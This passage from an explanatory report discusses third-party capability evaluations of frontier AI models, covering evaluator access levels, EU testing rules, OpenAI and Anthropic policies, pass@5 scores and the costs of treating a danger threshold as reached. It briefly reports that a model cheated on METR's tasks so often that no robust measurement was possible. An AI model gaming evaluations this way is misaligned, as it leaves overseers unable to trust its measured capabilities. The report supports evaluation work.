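| Grey-box | Some of what customers do not see, such as full reasoning or token probabilities, and substantial information about the model | More targeted elicitation and better diagnosis of failures |
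| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, with comprehensive information | Unrestricted fine-tuning, steering and soft prompts |

Black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. But it is a poor basis for bounding what someone with the weights could do, because the evaluator cannot try most of the methods that person could use.

A helpful-only version is useful at any of these levels because the evaluator doesn't have to search for jailbreaks. Visible reasoning makes it easier to tell a spurious failure from a real one. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that it can also reveal cheating, though not reliably.

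Time limits how much of this an evaluator can do. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish its elicitation procedure within a month. A team with only a week or two may have to stop while easy improvements remain, and a low score would then reflect the short schedule more than the model's capabilities.

METR has since gained better access, but it still could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Good access removes one obstacle to a bound, but the tasks must also be sound and difficult enough for the model.

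The European code would make some of this access routine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it requires developers to arrange independent testing and give the testers adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip this if it has shown the model is as safe as an established one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can do this work.

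The European Commission also asks developers to support testing after release by giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' test inputs without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. METR's review of the gpt-oss study had much less protection, because OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published.

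The companies promise less in their own policies. OpenAI commits to outside capability tests only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if such tests are "available and feasible". Anthropic plans for outsiders to review its Risk Reports and publish their comments, normally within 30 days. It requires a full review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a public or private review of all or part of any report.

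Anthropic's reviewers would see an almost unredacted report and must have no financial interest in the company. They could find a gap in the reasoning or notice that the evaluators never tried fine-tuning. But they would need access to the model to discover that a different scaffold would have doubled the score.

### What developers report

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The Future of Life Institute compared practices across eight companies' models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 score counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

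Readers can use such details to judge which third parties a score could cover. Five attempts are a reasonable stand-in for an impatient user but a weak one for an attacker who can check answers automatically. If a model completes a task on 2% of its attempts, as in the earlier example, five attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a success.

Deciding from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold often depends on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold concerns what the model could do inside Anthropic, not misuse by outsiders, but a developer faces the same difficulty whenever its tests become too easy to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous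 one.

Besides making the judgement, Anthropic took one of the precautions before it was sure the model required them. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable, although its policy required a similar analysis only for models past the threshold.

### Treating the threshold as reached

OpenAI says it has more generally treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. With a danger threshold of 60% and a margin of 15 points, a developer following this rule could rule out danger only for a model that scored below 45%. The developer would treat a model that scored 50% as dangerous, even though nobody had seen it reach 60%.

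On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a coming model, Astra. A model is Critical in this area if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI based this judgment on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

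The case for this approach is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the expected harm if a dangerous model goes out unprotected, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Acting early is worthwhile if:

q × r × H > C

Suppose H is $10 billion and the safeguards, costing $100 million, would prevent 80% of the harm. Acting early is then worthwhile whenever q is above 1.25%. Nobody can estimate q precisely, but the evaluator does not need to know whether it is 5% or 30%, so a weak bound may be enough to choose between acting and waiting.

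The formula also shows that the approach works badly for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, safeguards prevent very little of the harm, so r is close to zero. Treating such a model as dangerous therefore means not publishing it, and legitimate users lose everything they would have gained from it. This is why OpenAI put so much effort into fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release.

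Even for a hosted model, safeguards can make it much less useful. Those that stop a criminal from finding software flaws may also stop a company from finding flaws in its own products. A wider margin means safeguards apply sooner. If scores rise by 12 points a year, increasing the margin from 10 points to 20 makes the developer treat its models as dangerous ten months sooner. If the models were not dangerous during those months, the safeguards limited users without making anyone safer.

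Early classification can also weaken the incentive to test well, because a developer that has already decided to apply the safeguards has less reason to find out how capable the model is. It will still need to know when the model approaches the next threshold. The safety argument now also depends on the safeguards, so the developer has to show that attackers cannot get around them. That is another bound on what third parties can do, and it may be just as hard to establish.

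The incentive to wait is strongest at the highest thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet the required standard. Uncertainty therefore has much more serious consequences at Critical than at High. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Competition adds to the pressure, because one company's decision to release a dangerous model could weaken the precautions another company takes. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the same dangerous level without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.
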